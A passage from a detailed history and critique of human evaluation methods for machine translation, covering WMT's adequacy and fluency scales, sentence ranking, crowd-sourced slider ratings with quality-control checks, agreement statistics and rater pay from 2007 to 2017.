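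Raters also had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level of fluency from the next, so many made up their own rules or used the scales to rank. Callison-Burch and colleagues treated this as a weakness of the scales, but they could also have tried writing better instructions. They tested the scales only with several translations side by side, which encourages ranking. The LDC's raters had seen one translation at a time and judged its fluency before they saw a reference. The kappas in the table therefore come from WMT's version of the task and may not apply to the LDC's.

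The difference in speed is also less clear than it looks, because the 26 seconds covered two scores. Each score took 13 seconds on average, compared with 20 seconds to place a sentence in a ranking. Collecting only adequacy scores might have been faster than ranking, but it wouldn't necessarily have halved the time, because raters would still have had to understand each translation.

Higher agreement doesn't mean higher validity. Constituent ranking had the highest kappas and took the least time. The reasoning that favoured ranking over scores therefore also favoured replacing sentence ranking with constituent ranking, but WMT's organisers kept sentence ranking. Raters can easily agree on the best translation of a phrase such as "other basic services" without knowing whether the rest of the sentence is right.

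The two ranking tasks sometimes gave very different results. For parliamentary speeches translated from English into German, the commercial system SYSTRAN came first of six in sentence ranking and fifth in constituent ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of only .03. The same system came first on adequacy, fluency and both kinds of ranking in just five of the 14 combinations of language pair and text type. The choice of question also affected which automatic metrics seemed best.

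### Are adequacy and fluency the same thing?

Callison-Burch and colleagues also objected to the scales because people seem to have a hard time separating adequacy from fluency. They took the high correlation between the two scores as a sign that the distinction "might be false".

However, the correlations they cite compare systems, not individual translations. For each of 12 combinations of language pair and text type, they ranked between five and eight systems by average adequacy and by average fluency. The correlations between the two rankings were between .71 and 1.00, so systems that conveyed meaning better also tended to produce more fluent text. Raters who separated the two criteria perfectly could have produced the same result. Carroll's two scales had also nearly coincided once he averaged over many sentences, even though they diverged on single sentences.

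Graham and colleagues add that raters gave the adequacy and fluency scores at the same time, which could have inflated the correlation. They suggest collecting the scores at separate times, so that each judgment is independent and raters don't see the reference before judging fluency.

The results for sentence ranking fit this explanation. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the adequacy and fluency orders correlated .89 with each other. The order from sentence ranking, which raters did on separate screens, correlated .79 with adequacy and .83 with fluency. It was closer to fluency than to adequacy in nine of the 12 combinations. With so few systems, this may be chance, but Miller and Beebe-Center's raters had also seemed to judge mostly the language when asked for a single overall score.

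Even a high correlation between the two scores for individual translations would be open to interpretation. Graham and colleagues argue that psychologists would take it as a good sign, because measures that should be related in theory turn out to be related in practice. This would be a reason to believe that both scores have something to do with translation quality. But if one score always predicted the other, collecting the second would add nothing.

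Denkowski and Lavie think adequacy and fluency scores go together for good reasons. Very disfluent text loses marks for adequacy, as it could on Carroll's and ARPA's scales. In many languages, a small change in word order or word form can also alter the meaning, so a translation that conveys the full meaning of the source must be almost fluent.

Graham and colleagues accept that perfect adequacy implies fluency, but say that one can infer very little about fluency from a lower adequacy score. Even the first claim is doubtful, since ARPA's August 1994 data included translations with high adequacy that were not fluent.

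Anyone who needs a single number, for example to tune an automatic metric, also has to decide how much weight to give adequacy and fluency, and Denkowski and Lavie saw no obvious way to do this. NIST avoided the problem in its 2008 and 2009 evaluations by asking only about adequacy, on a seven-point scale that allowed finer distinctions.

Graham and colleagues describe the kappa of .25 for NIST's scale as lower than the values for WMT's scales in 2007, but they compare it with the relative values of .28 and .31. If NIST's figure counts identical scores, as kappas for a scale normally do, the matching figures from 2007 are .226 for adequacy and .250 for fluency. By that comparison, dropping fluency and adding two categories made little difference to agreement. Even this comparison is rough, because the two evaluations had different numbers of categories, texts and raters.

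### Why raters disagree

Denkowski and Lavie give several reasons why careful raters choose different adequacy scores. Suppose a translation leaves out the "not" in a long sentence. One rater might say it expresses "most" of the meaning because only one word is missing, while another might choose "none" because the translation means the opposite of the original. The scale doesn't specify whether to judge by the number of missing words or by how much the error changes the meaning.

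In a sentence of 40 or 50 words, raters also have to decide which phrases matter most. Short sentences are hard to rate when their quality falls near the boundary between two categories, and even the same rater may choose a different category when rating the sentence again.

Ranking solves some of these problems. Two translations that differ in one word may belong in the same category on a five-point scale, but a rater can still say which is better. This is especially useful when comparing many similar systems.

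Ranking doesn't help when translations contain different kinds of errors. Denkowski and Lavie imagine three translations that are identical except for one word. One system translated it incorrectly, another dropped it, and the third left it in the original language. Raters can't order these consistently, and if they call them a three-way tie, we learn little about any of the systems. Longer sentences pose the same problem when one translation has a negated verb, another lacks several function words, and a third has a mistranslated phrase. Raters still have to decide how serious each error is, just as they do with an adequacy scale.

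Long sentences may be harder to rank than to score, since raters have to keep several in mind. Some raters split the sentences into phrases and compared those, but different people split them differently, and the same person didn't always split them the same way.

Disagreements between raters are also harder to resolve with rankings than with scores. Scores of 3 and 5 for the same translation can be averaged to a reasonable estimate of 4, but if one rater prefers translation A and another prefers B, their judgments cancel out. More raters can reveal a majority, though a metric that has to predict each judgment will always get one of those two wrong.

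### Ranking's own problems

WMT made sentence ranking its main method in 2008. Each screen of five translations gave ten pairwise comparisons, and a system's score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

A score based on rankings doesn't show how much better one system is than another. A translation gets the same credit for being slightly better than its competitor as for being perfect when its competitor is unreadable. The score also can't show whether translation is improving from year to year, because the best system in a poor group and the best in an excellent group can have the same score. Graham and colleagues considered the lack of long-term comparison a major gap in how the field measured progress.

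Ranking also requires more comparisons as more systems enter, because n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight systems make 28 pairs, while the 26 entries for German–English in 2010, including the reference, made 325. Raters made 10,424 comparisons for German–English that year, or about 32 per pair. If two systems are equally good and there are no ties, the share of 32 comparisons that one of them wins has a standard error of about nine percentage points. In 2011 the organisers had 148 systems to evaluate across all tasks (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011, *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*).

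The organisers pooled each system's comparisons, so they didn't need a reliable result for every pair. But this made a system's score depend partly on what it was compared with. Frequent comparisons with the reference could lower the score, and comparisons with a weak system could raise it.

Bojar and colleagues found that these choices could change the results. They studied English–Czech translation at WMT 2010, where CU-BOJAR was a statistical system from Charles University in Prague, and PC-TRANS was a commercial one:

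| | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won or tied | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Comparisons won | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Wins as a share of wins and losses | 56.7% | 56.6% |

CU-BOJAR led on the official score because it tied more often, but PC-TRANS led if only wins counted. Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties, which makes the two systems practically level (last row, calculated from their figures).

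A third system, CU-TECTO, beat CU-BOJAR in 37 of their 81 direct comparisons, lost 29 and tied 15, but its official score was lower, at 60.1%. Bojar and colleagues couldn't tell whether CU-TECTO had been unlucky with its other opponents or whether 81 comparisons were too few.

### Testing the raters on two systems

To find out which system was better, Bojar and colleagues asked each system's main author to compare the two systems' translations of the 63 sentences, without knowing which system had produced which. Each slightly preferred his own. CU-BOJAR's author preferred CU-BOJAR on 23 sentences and CU-TECTO on 18, while CU-TECTO's author preferred CU-TECTO on 18 and CU-BOJAR on 11.

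These margins are small enough to be due to chance. They might also reflect taste, since people are likely to build systems that avoid the errors they consider serious. Four other people were just as divided, with two preferring CU-BOJAR (24 to 23 and 32 to 20) and two preferring CU-TECTO (12 to 10 and 27 to 25). All six gave the same answer on only 24% of the sentences.

A faulty reference caused one of the disagreements. The English source read "FCC awarded a tunnel in Slovenia for 64 million", but the Czech reference meant that FCC *was* awarded the tunnel. Three raters accepted both translations because they matched the source, and three rejected both because they didn't match the reference. In 2006, a rater had also told Koehn and Monz that as many as 10% of the references might be wrong.

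Raters were sometimes inconsistent even when the translations were identical. Two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. The same rater ranked the pair twice, giving them a 2 and a 5 one time and a 5 and a 4 the other.

Sentence length also affected how well raters agreed. Bojar and colleagues found that, when they left out comparisons with the reference, different raters agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to about ten words, but the median sentence had 20. They recommended showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences into clauses.

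They also describe an experiment by Berka, Černý and Bojar that bears on validity. Readers answered three yes-or-no questions about short texts that the English–Czech systems had translated. Readers of CU-TECTO's translations did best, although the system had come only fourth in WMT's ranking. Because the texts were different from WMT's, a small group then ranked translations of the quiz texts, and CU-TECTO was again among the lowest. The ranking would have misled people who wanted facts from these texts, much as ARPA's scores for LINGSTAT may have misled readers of Japanese news. Koehn had ended his 2007 talk with a similar point, that evaluators should care about how useful machine translation is, not how good it is.

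### Agreement falls

Better agreement had been the main reason for adopting ranking. These are the kappas that Denkowski and Lavie report for 2007 to 2009, and Graham and colleagues for 2010 to 2012:

| Year | Different raters | Same rater twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | .37 | .62 |
| 2008 | .37 | .54 |
| 2009 | .32 | .56 |
| 2010 | .44 | .60 |
| 2011 | .38 | .56 |
| 2012 | .28 | .46 |

The decline was uneven, partly because of what the organisers counted. The 2010 figure of .44 leaves out comparisons with the human reference. Including them raises it to .49, because raters easily agree that a human translation is better. Using actual ties to calculate chance agreement lowers kappa, but only by .03 to .04 in the 2010 data, so a change in the formula couldn't explain the drop to .28.

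Denkowski and Lavie attribute the early decline to the growing number of similar systems. Raters who choose between nearly identical translations will disagree more, whatever the method. The scales might therefore have done worse in 2012 as well, but WMT's organisers had stopped using them to compare systems and couldn't check.

When Callison-Burch and colleagues turned raters' scores into rankings in 2007, agreement between raters had a kappa of .28 for fluency and .31 for adequacy. By 2012, raters who ranked directly agreed with each other about as well. Individual raters were less consistent with themselves than they had been with the scales, at .46 compared with .54 for both fluency and adequacy. Graham and colleagues asked whether the field had been right to abandon scores, and called for a systematic study of which way of asking produced the most consistent answers.

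## 2013 to 2015: continuous scales and ratings from the crowd alone

Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, all at the University of Melbourne, were four of the five people who had called for a systematic study of rating methods, and they went on to start one. They returned to scoring translations, with separate questions about adequacy and fluency, but changed nearly everything else about WMT's 2007 scales. They hired all their raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

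### A statement and a slider

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, suspected that the five categories were a cause of inconsistency. On a continuous scale, a rater who thinks a text falls between two categories can choose a point between them. Psychologists have used such scales since the 1920s, originally asking people to mark a cross on a printed line, usually 100 mm long.

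In the full version of the method, which Graham and colleagues describe, rating works as follows:

1. The worker accepts a task of 100 texts, which are all for adequacy or all for fluency.
2. The screen shows one translation. In an adequacy task, a reference appears above it in grey. The source sentence never appears.
3. The worker reads a statement, either that the text is fluent English or that it adequately expresses the meaning of the grey text.
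4. The worker drags a slider from the middle towards "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree". The slider has 100 points, with marks at the quarters but no numbers.
5. The next translation appears, and the worker can't go back.

The statements replace labels such as "non-native English". Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, note that ratings can depend heavily on the wording of such labels, as medical researchers found when they asked patients about their health. With statements, both questions can use the same two labels, so any bias in the labels should at least be the same for both.

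They left out the source because few people know two languages really well, and because they doubted that raters would read it with a reference on the screen. Some of WMT's raters may have compared the translations only with the reference, while others also read the source.

This makes the reference the only evidence of what the source means, so raters have nothing to check it against. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a French reference that used "planche de béton" (concrete plank) for a concrete crash barrier.

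### Checking raters without experts

Anyone can sign up for Mechanical Turk, and some workers click at random, by hand or with a program. Researchers usually caught them by comparing their answers with those of experts. WMT did this in 2012, using items from earlier years that system developers had largely agreed on.

Graham and colleagues objected to screening workers by their agreement with experts, for several reasons. Experts often disagree with each other, so a good worker may fail the comparison. A worker who is consistently more lenient than the experts may also fail, even though standardising could correct for leniency. And keeping only the workers who agree with the experts automatically raises agreement among those who remain.

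They instead compared each worker's scores with the same worker's other scores. Of the 100 texts in a task, 70 are translations by the systems under test. The other 30 are for quality control:

- ten exact repeats of system translations
- ten damaged copies of other system translations
- ten human references for sentences that also appear in a system's translation

At least 40 other texts separate the two members of each pair, so that workers are unlikely to remember their first score.

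A program makes the damaged copies. For fluency, it picks two words and repeats them elsewhere in the sentence, so that "The pharmacy closes at six today" might become "The at pharmacy closes pharmacy at six today". Repeating words may not change the meaning much, so for adequacy the program deletes a run of words instead:

| Length of the translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 words | 1 |
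| 4–5 words | 2 |
| 6–8 words | 3 |
| 9–15 words | 4 |
| 16–20 words | 5 |
| More than 20 words | about a fifth |

The pharmacy sentence would lose three words and might become "The pharmacy today". Graham and colleagues settled on these numbers by trial and error, after finding that deleting two words from a long, poor translation often made little difference.

A careful worker should give similar scores to repeats and lower scores to damaged copies. The 2013 version tests whether the drop for damaged copies is significantly larger than the difference between repeats, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the scores vary equally:

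t = (mean drop − mean repeat difference) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for the two kinds of pair, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. Suppose a worker's ten repeats differ by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and the ten damaged copies lose 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Then t = 15 / 7.72 = 1.94, and the p-value is about 0.035. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the worker passes.

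If the worker scores the damaged copies only 20 points lower on average, t falls to 1.30 and the worker fails despite the clear difference. The same worker would pass after a second task with the same averages, because 20 pairs of each kind are stronger evidence than ten. A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that everyone who failed was cheating. Graham and colleagues recognised this and paid many of the workers whose scores they discarded, refusing payment only when the answers were clearly automatic or extremely careless.

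The damaged copies test only some of the skills that rating requires. A worker could pass the adequacy check by giving low scores to any text much shorter than the reference, without understanding either one. The check also can't show whether a worker would notice that "opens" had replaced "closes", because the program never substitutes a wrong word.

The researchers discard the workers who fail, then convert the remaining scores to z-scores. Each task contains roughly equal numbers of translations from every system, so a worker's average should depend little on which systems were in the task.

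### Five buttons against a slider

The 2013 experiment was meant to vary only the scale, whereas WMT's 2007 comparison of scoring and ranking had changed several things at once. Workers judged the fluency of 560 translations for each method, using either a slider or five buttons from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Both groups responded to the same statement and saw one text at a time.

To calculate kappa for the slider, Graham and colleagues divided it into five equal parts:

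| Kappa, five categories | Buttons | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater twice, all workers | .505 | .496 |
| Same rater twice, after filtering | .517 | .647 |
| Different raters, all workers | .160 | .119 |
| Different raters, after filtering | .084 | .128 |
| Different raters, after filtering and standardising | – | .169 |

Before filtering, rater agreement was slightly lower with the slider than with the buttons, partly because a small movement of the slider can shift a rating into the next category.

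The improvement came from filtering and standardising the slider scores after collection. Filtering made individual raters much more consistent but hardly affected agreement between different raters. Adding standardisation raised agreement between raters to .169, about the same as the .160 for unfiltered button scores.

The rise in kappa from .496 to .647 is partly a product of the filter, which tends to keep workers who give repeated items similar scores, the same similarity that kappa measures. Graham and colleagues criticised a similar circularity in filtering workers by their agreement with experts. The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the same filter barely changed kappa for buttons. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the filter uses t-tests, which are less suited to five-point scores.

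Filtering also changed the mix of languages. It kept 62.5% of the slider judgments for Spanish and 57.9% for French, but only 10% for English and none for German. So the "before" figure covers four languages, while the "after" figure covers three and depends much more on Spanish and French.

Only 13.1% of workers passed Welch's test, and they had made 23.5% of the judgments. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the differences rather than their averages, passed 35.7% of workers. When workers who passed Welch's test scored the same text twice, their two scores differed by 9.5 points on average, compared with 14.0 for all workers. Scores from two different workers who passed still differed by 25.2 points on average, compared with 28.9 for all workers.

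The paper's headline gain in agreement between raters is .144, from a kappa of .331 before filtering to .475 after filtering and standardising. This was calculated with the slider divided into two categories instead of five. Standardising without filtering gave .510, so filtering lowered agreement in this case. Graham and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting agreement on standardised scores.

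The groups using buttons and sliders may also have differed in more than their scale. In a sample ranking of 11 systems, average slider scores ranged from 44.62 to 69.60, but average button scores ranged only from 1.90 to 2.00. Five-point scales had separated systems much better at WMT in 2006. Perhaps more of the workers who used buttons clicked without reading, which would give every system roughly the same average. If so, even the comparison of unfiltered scores doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

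### Eight ways to ask about fluency

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*, collected 91,100 more judgments to look for causes of inconsistency. They used eight set-ups and seven language pairs. The basic set-up was the marked slider with the "fluent English" statement. Each variation changed one thing:

- The question. One version asked how fluent the writer of the text was, because people usually call a person fluent, not a text. Another asked whether the text was clearly written.
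- The slider. One had no marks along the line, and another displayed the number at the current position.
- The reference. One version showed a fluent human translation for comparison.
- Foreign words. One version left in words that a system had failed to translate. The basic set-up removed them, because a rater who happened to know the source language might be more forgiving.

The experiment could have shown which way of asking was most consistent, but the paper reports agreement only for all set-ups together, so it is unclear whether numbers on the slider or a reference on the screen made any difference. Among workers who passed quality control, scores for repeated items differed by 13.3 points on average, and damaged copies scored 21.3 points lower than the originals. With the slider divided into two categories, kappa was .68 for the same rater and .37 for different raters.

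The study does show what careful and careless workers look like:

| Average score | Worker B | Worker D |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copies | 31.5 | 87.6 |
| System translations | 52.8 | 85.2 |
| Human references | 92.6 | 81.3 |

Worker B put the three kinds of text in the expected order. Worker D gave the damaged copies the highest scores, and the researchers refused to pay for the work. The fastest task took 22 seconds, or 0.22 seconds per text, which suggests that a program did it. Slow work was not necessarily good, because some people may have left the page open while doing something else.

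Of the 536 workers, 49% passed. All 536 had an approval rate of at least 95% on Mechanical Turk, so previous approval was a poor substitute for checking the ratings themselves. The pass rate was much higher than the 13.1% in the first experiment, but the test was also easier because it checked only whether damaged copies scored lower than the originals, without comparing that drop with the difference between repeats. The worker in the example above whose scores fell by 20 points would fail the first test after one task but pass this one.

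The method also needs enough people who speak the language. An English–Czech task attracted so few workers that the researchers abandoned it.

### Adding adequacy and measuring progress

In 2014 the group added the adequacy question and used both questions to measure how much machine translation had improved between 2007 and 2012. WMT's rankings couldn't measure this because the two years' systems had translated different texts, so raters couldn't rank their translations against each other.

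Graham and colleagues had workers rate translations by the best system from each year. They also had one current system translate both years' texts, to estimate how much harder the 2012 texts were. The gain was:

gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

Averaged over seven language pairs, this gave:

- Fluency: (58.0 − 53.5) + (64.1 − 58.2) = 10.4 points
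- Adequacy: (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7) = 10.3 points

The raw difference between the best systems was small, and most of the estimated gain comes from the correction for harder texts. The correction assumes that harder texts lower every system's score by the same number of points. The 2007 texts had also been public for years, so the current system's training data might have included them. This would have raised its scores on those texts and made the estimated gain too large.

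The English–German results show why adequacy and fluency need to be rated separately. The current system's adequacy score was lower on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts (57.4 compared with 60.3), but its fluency score was higher (54.1 compared with 52.3). Both differences were statistically significant. Used alone, the two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about which texts were easier for the system.

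The study collected more than 220,000 ratings, about 140,000 of them from workers who passed quality control. The pass rate was 58% for fluency and 52% for adequacy. Fluency ratings took 13 seconds on average, and adequacy ratings took 18. Assessing a system cost about $30, roughly half of which paid for unusable work.

### Repeating WMT's 2012 evaluation

The largest test repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of 12 Spanish–English and 11 English–Spanish systems, using the original translations but new raters. Workers made about 82,000 adequacy judgments and 62,000 fluency judgments, including the quality-control items. About half of these judgments were usable:

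| | Workers who passed | Share of judgments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English, adequacy | 94 of 319 | 35% |
| Spanish–English, fluency | 53 of 102 | 52% |
| English–Spanish, adequacy | 21 of 45 | 71% |
| English–Spanish, fluency | 21 of 37 | 64% |

Graham and colleagues ranked the systems by adequacy first. For each pair, they tested whether one system's standardised scores were significantly higher, using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to Mann–Whitney. If there was no significant difference in adequacy, they tested fluency. These are the average raw scores for some of the Spanish–English systems:

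| System | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| B | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| C | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| G | 59.2 | 52.6 |
| J | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| M | 42.6 | 33.1 |

System A alone ranked first because its adequacy was significantly higher than that of every other system. B and C tied on adequacy, and B ranked higher because it was more fluent. J was more fluent than G, but G ranked higher because its adequacy was significantly higher. In English–Spanish, fluency helped separate five systems that had tied for second place.

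This rule can give a small difference in adequacy more influence than a large one in fluency. G ranked above J because it was ahead by 0.9 points on adequacy, although it was behind by 3.5 on fluency. Using fluency as a tie-breaker also gives it more weight when there are fewer adequacy ratings. Each system had about 1,280 of these, and with only 300, G's lead would probably have counted as a tie and J would have won.

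Standardising made little difference, as expected when every worker rates a similar mix of systems. Its largest effect was in English–Spanish, where it moved system K from last place to eighth.

The order of the systems was similar to WMT's, with a few exceptions. In Spanish–English, for example, WMT had ranked D significantly above B, but the new ratings showed no difference in adequacy and better fluency for B. In English–Spanish, the new ratings didn't confirm three of WMT's significant differences. The similarity suggests that workers without the source text can rank systems much as WMT's raters did, but it doesn't show which method was right where they disagreed.

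### Was the comparison with ranking fair?

Graham and colleagues claimed that rating had two large advantages over ranking. Spanish–English ratings took 25.5 seconds for adequacy and 12.3 for fluency, compared with 50.9 seconds for a WMT judgment. Using what they considered equal numbers of judgments, they also found significant differences in 69.7% of Spanish–English system pairs, compared with 19.7% for ranking. For English–Spanish, the figures were 65.5% and 16.4%.

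The difference in speed is doubtful. According to Callison-Burch and colleagues, the 2012 evaluation took 336 usable hours and produced 61,695 rankings of individual translations, or about 20 seconds each. On that basis, ranking a translation was faster than rating its adequacy and slower than rating its fluency. The 50.9-second figure may be specific to Spanish–English or be for a different unit of work.

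The difference in significant results also seems too large because of how Graham and colleagues counted judgments. WMT had 475 rankings per Spanish–English system. Each ranking compares a system's translation with four others, which gives about 1,900 comparisons per system before removing ties. They appear to have treated each ranking as a single comparison, which would leave out most of the information in the rankings.

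Other figures support this explanation. At the stricter 1% level, ranking reportedly found significant differences for only 6.1% of pairs, or four out of 66. But in WMT's official results, the last-placed system, UK, won just 19% of its comparisons, with about 140 against each opponent. UK's results alone should have produced more than four significant differences. WMT's organisers reported that they could separate around 40% of pairs at the 1% level for most languages. The slider separated 56.1% at that level, so it probably did better than ranking, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than nine.

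Fluency ratings may also have contributed to the slider's result. A rough calculation from the average scores suggests that 475 adequacy ratings per system would separate about 58% of pairs of Spanish–English systems at the 5% level. Adding 475 fluency ratings per system to break ties would raise this to about 74%. The reported 69.7% falls between these figures, so it may have relied on both sets of ratings, twice as many as the comparison implies.

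Several other differences make the comparison hard to interpret:

- Discarded work. The count includes only ratings from workers who passed. For Spanish–English adequacy, the researchers collected nearly three ratings for each one they kept. WMT also filtered its crowd workers, but many of its raters were researchers whose work it trusted.
- The language. English–Spanish had the lowest agreement between raters of WMT's eight language pairs in 2012, with a kappa of .176. In the 2013 slider experiment, Spanish had the highest share of usable judgments. A replication in German might have gone very differently.
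- The statistical tests. WMT's rankings show only which translation won, so the researchers used a sign test, which counts wins and losses. The Wilcoxon test uses the order of all the scores. This is a real advantage of collecting scores, but it comes partly from the analysis rather than from better judgments.
- The task. Raters used a slider instead of ranking, saw one text instead of five, answered questions about adequacy and fluency instead of overall quality, and had no source. The result doesn't show how much each change helped.

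The researchers also chose the direction of each test after seeing which system was ahead. With this choice, two equally good systems would produce a "significant" difference about 10% of the time at the nominal 5% level. This affects both methods, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes both look more conclusive than they are.

Finding more significant differences doesn't make a method more valid. If workers consistently preferred translations that resembled the reference, collecting more ratings would just make this preference statistically significant.

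### What the raters earned

Workers in the replication received $0.50 for rating 100 texts for fluency and $0.90 for adequacy. The average times for workers who passed quality control imply these hourly rates:

| | Minutes per task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English, fluency | 20.5 | $1.46 |
| Spanish–English, adequacy | 42.5 | $1.27 |
| English–Spanish, fluency | 20 | $1.50 |
| English–Spanish, adequacy | 48.3 | $1.12 |

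The US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, 5 to 6.5 times what the workers were paid. The reported cost of about $40 per system for each question therefore depends heavily on low pay.

Graham and colleagues had already reported that hourly pay in their study of eight set-ups averaged $1.86 for all workers but only $1.61 for those who passed. Paying a fixed amount per task rewarded speed, so careful raters earned less. The researchers acknowledged that some workers probably relied on the income. Their university's ethics advisers had decided that the study didn't need a full review because asking people to judge translations was similar to a taste test.

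The paper on the replication reports that pay had to stay low because offering $1 or more per task attracted many more people who tried to earn money with as little effort as possible. It attributes this problem to the lack of a good reputation system on Mechanical Turk, and suggests that the replication's quality checks could help build one.

This is a reason to expect more wasted work at higher pay, but it doesn't show that the final ratings would be worse, since the filter is designed to remove careless workers. Researchers could also advertise a low basic rate and pay a bonus to everyone who passes the filter. In 2014 the same group had raised the pay it offered for French and German to $1 per task because too few people had accepted the original offer.

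### Are two questions more valid than one?

The group also gave a theoretical reason for asking about both adequacy and fluency. They argued that psychologists consider a scale more valid when it has more items, so two questions should measure translation quality better than one. In 2012 Graham and colleagues had added the condition that the items themselves must be valid.

Adding questions mainly improves reliability, because averaging the answers reduces random error. If two questions measure the same thing equally well and their answers have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average is 2r / (1 + r). With r = 0.5, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But asking a second person the same question would have a similar effect, so the gain isn't a reason to ask about fluency in particular. The replication used fluency only to break ties and didn't average the two scores.

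A better argument is that translation quality includes both meaning and language, so a question about only one would miss the other. But adding a fluency score would make the result a worse guide for readers who only want the meaning.

Graham and colleagues had suggested that the high correlations between adequacy and fluency at WMT in 2007 might be inflated because raters gave both scores at the same time. In the replication, workers rated adequacy and fluency in separate tasks, but the systems' average standardised scores still correlated at about .98 for Spanish–English and .89 for English–Spanish, calculated from the published averages. The Spanish–English figure drops to about .94 without system M, which scored far below the others on both questions.

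Rating adequacy and fluency at the same time therefore can't be the main reason for the high correlations between systems. Better systems' translations tended to be both more accurate and more fluent, although adequacy and fluency sometimes differed enough to rank two systems in opposite orders, as with G and J.

Fluency was also cheaper to measure. Rating it took less than half as long as rating adequacy, and in Spanish–English 52% of workers passed the fluency check, compared with 29% for adequacy. The best and worst systems were also further apart on fluency (1.02 standard deviations) than on adequacy (0.75). A researcher who wanted the most significant differences for the least money would have chosen fluency, even though fluency ratings can't show whether a translation has the right meaning.

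## 2016 to 2020: one adequacy question becomes the standard

WMT's organisers chose adequacy instead, after trying both sliders in 2016.

The official results for 2016 still came from ranking. Members of 33 research groups spent about 940 hours ranking translations (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). Agreement between raters averaged a kappa of .36, up from .26 in 2013, the last year crowd workers helped with the ranking.

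At the same time, workers on Mechanical Turk rated translations into English from six languages for adequacy and fluency, and translations from English into Russian for adequacy only:

| | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 341,520 | 130,720 |
| Ratings kept | 168,000 (49%) | 57,120 (44%) |
| Workers who passed | 735 of 1,307 | 380 of 864 |
| Average kept per system | 2,666 | 1,120 |

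The organisers had changed the program that made the damaged copies so that it replaced some words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the references instead of deleting them. Workers could therefore no longer pass the adequacy check just by marking down short texts. A random phrase is still much easier to spot than a single wrong word, such as "opens" in place of "closes".

For each language pair, the organisers compared the systems' average adequacy scores with their official scores, which the TrueSkill algorithm calculated from wins and losses. The correlations ranged from .92 for Romanian–English to .997 for Czech–English.

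One very bad system can produce much of such a correlation. In Russian–English, the correlation was .96, but it falls to about .78 without the system that came last by both methods (calculated from the published averages). For the nine remaining systems, fluency correlates with the ranking at about .69, and the sum of adequacy and fluency at about .89. Nine systems are too few to be sure, but people who ranked whole translations seem to have considered both meaning and fluency.

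### Why WMT changed its method

Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, slides for the 2016 conference, gave three reasons for using the slider alone the following year. The slider's results correlated highly with the ranking, crowd workers could do all the rating for translations into English, and it seemed to need less than half the time. Ranking took about eight hours per system, while 500 slider ratings, which might be enough, would take two and a half hours.

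The slider was hardly faster for each translation. Rating took 18 seconds per translation (100 in half an hour), and ranking took 20 (15 in five minutes). The saving depended on needing fewer translations to tell the systems apart. Graham warned that the trial hadn't fairly compared how many translations each method needed, because the organisers had merged identical translations to get extra comparisons for ranking but not for the slider.

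*Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) reports that direct assessment of adequacy became the official method for all 14 language pairs in 2017. Researchers still had to do much of the rating for translations into languages other than English, for which crowd workers were scarce. WMT asked each team that entered an automatic metric to contribute about eight hours of rating.

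The organisers still used ranking in some tests of metrics on single translations. They wanted to average 15 people's ratings of each translation, but had too few ratings for five language pairs. For those five, they went back to comparing translations of the same sentence, and counted one as better only if its score was more than 25 points higher. For English–Czech, this rule discarded about half of the 67,404 available pairs of translations.

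### Why fluency lost its place

In the 2016 trial, Bojar and colleagues again used fluency only for tie-breaking and diagnosis. Giving adequacy priority in this way was not a reason to stop asking about fluency.

Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, argued for dropping the fluency question. It had been a safeguard against reference bias, a tendency to favour translations that resemble the reference, because fluency raters see no reference. But experiments had found no sign of this bias in adequacy ratings, so the safeguard seemed unnecessary to them. When money was short, they preferred to spend it on rating more translations for adequacy.

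This argument doesn't address the group's earlier claim that two questions measure translation quality better than one. It also came just as a new kind of system made fluency more interesting. The University of Edinburgh had entered neural systems, which translate with a neural network, in 2016. Here are their average scores for translation into English, with the best score by any other system:

| Source language | Adequacy: neural | Adequacy: best other | Fluency: neural | Fluency: best other |
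|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 75.4 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 69.3 |
| German | 75.8 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 72.7 |
| Romanian | 71.2 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |
| Russian | 71.1 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 72.2 |

Edinburgh's systems were the most fluent in all four languages but the most adequate in only two. In ARPA's 1994 data, fluent English had been a fairly reliable sign that a system had got the meaning right. Edinburgh's scores were an early hint that fluency was becoming a less reliable sign, which adequacy ratings alone would not have shown.

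### Does the reference influence raters?

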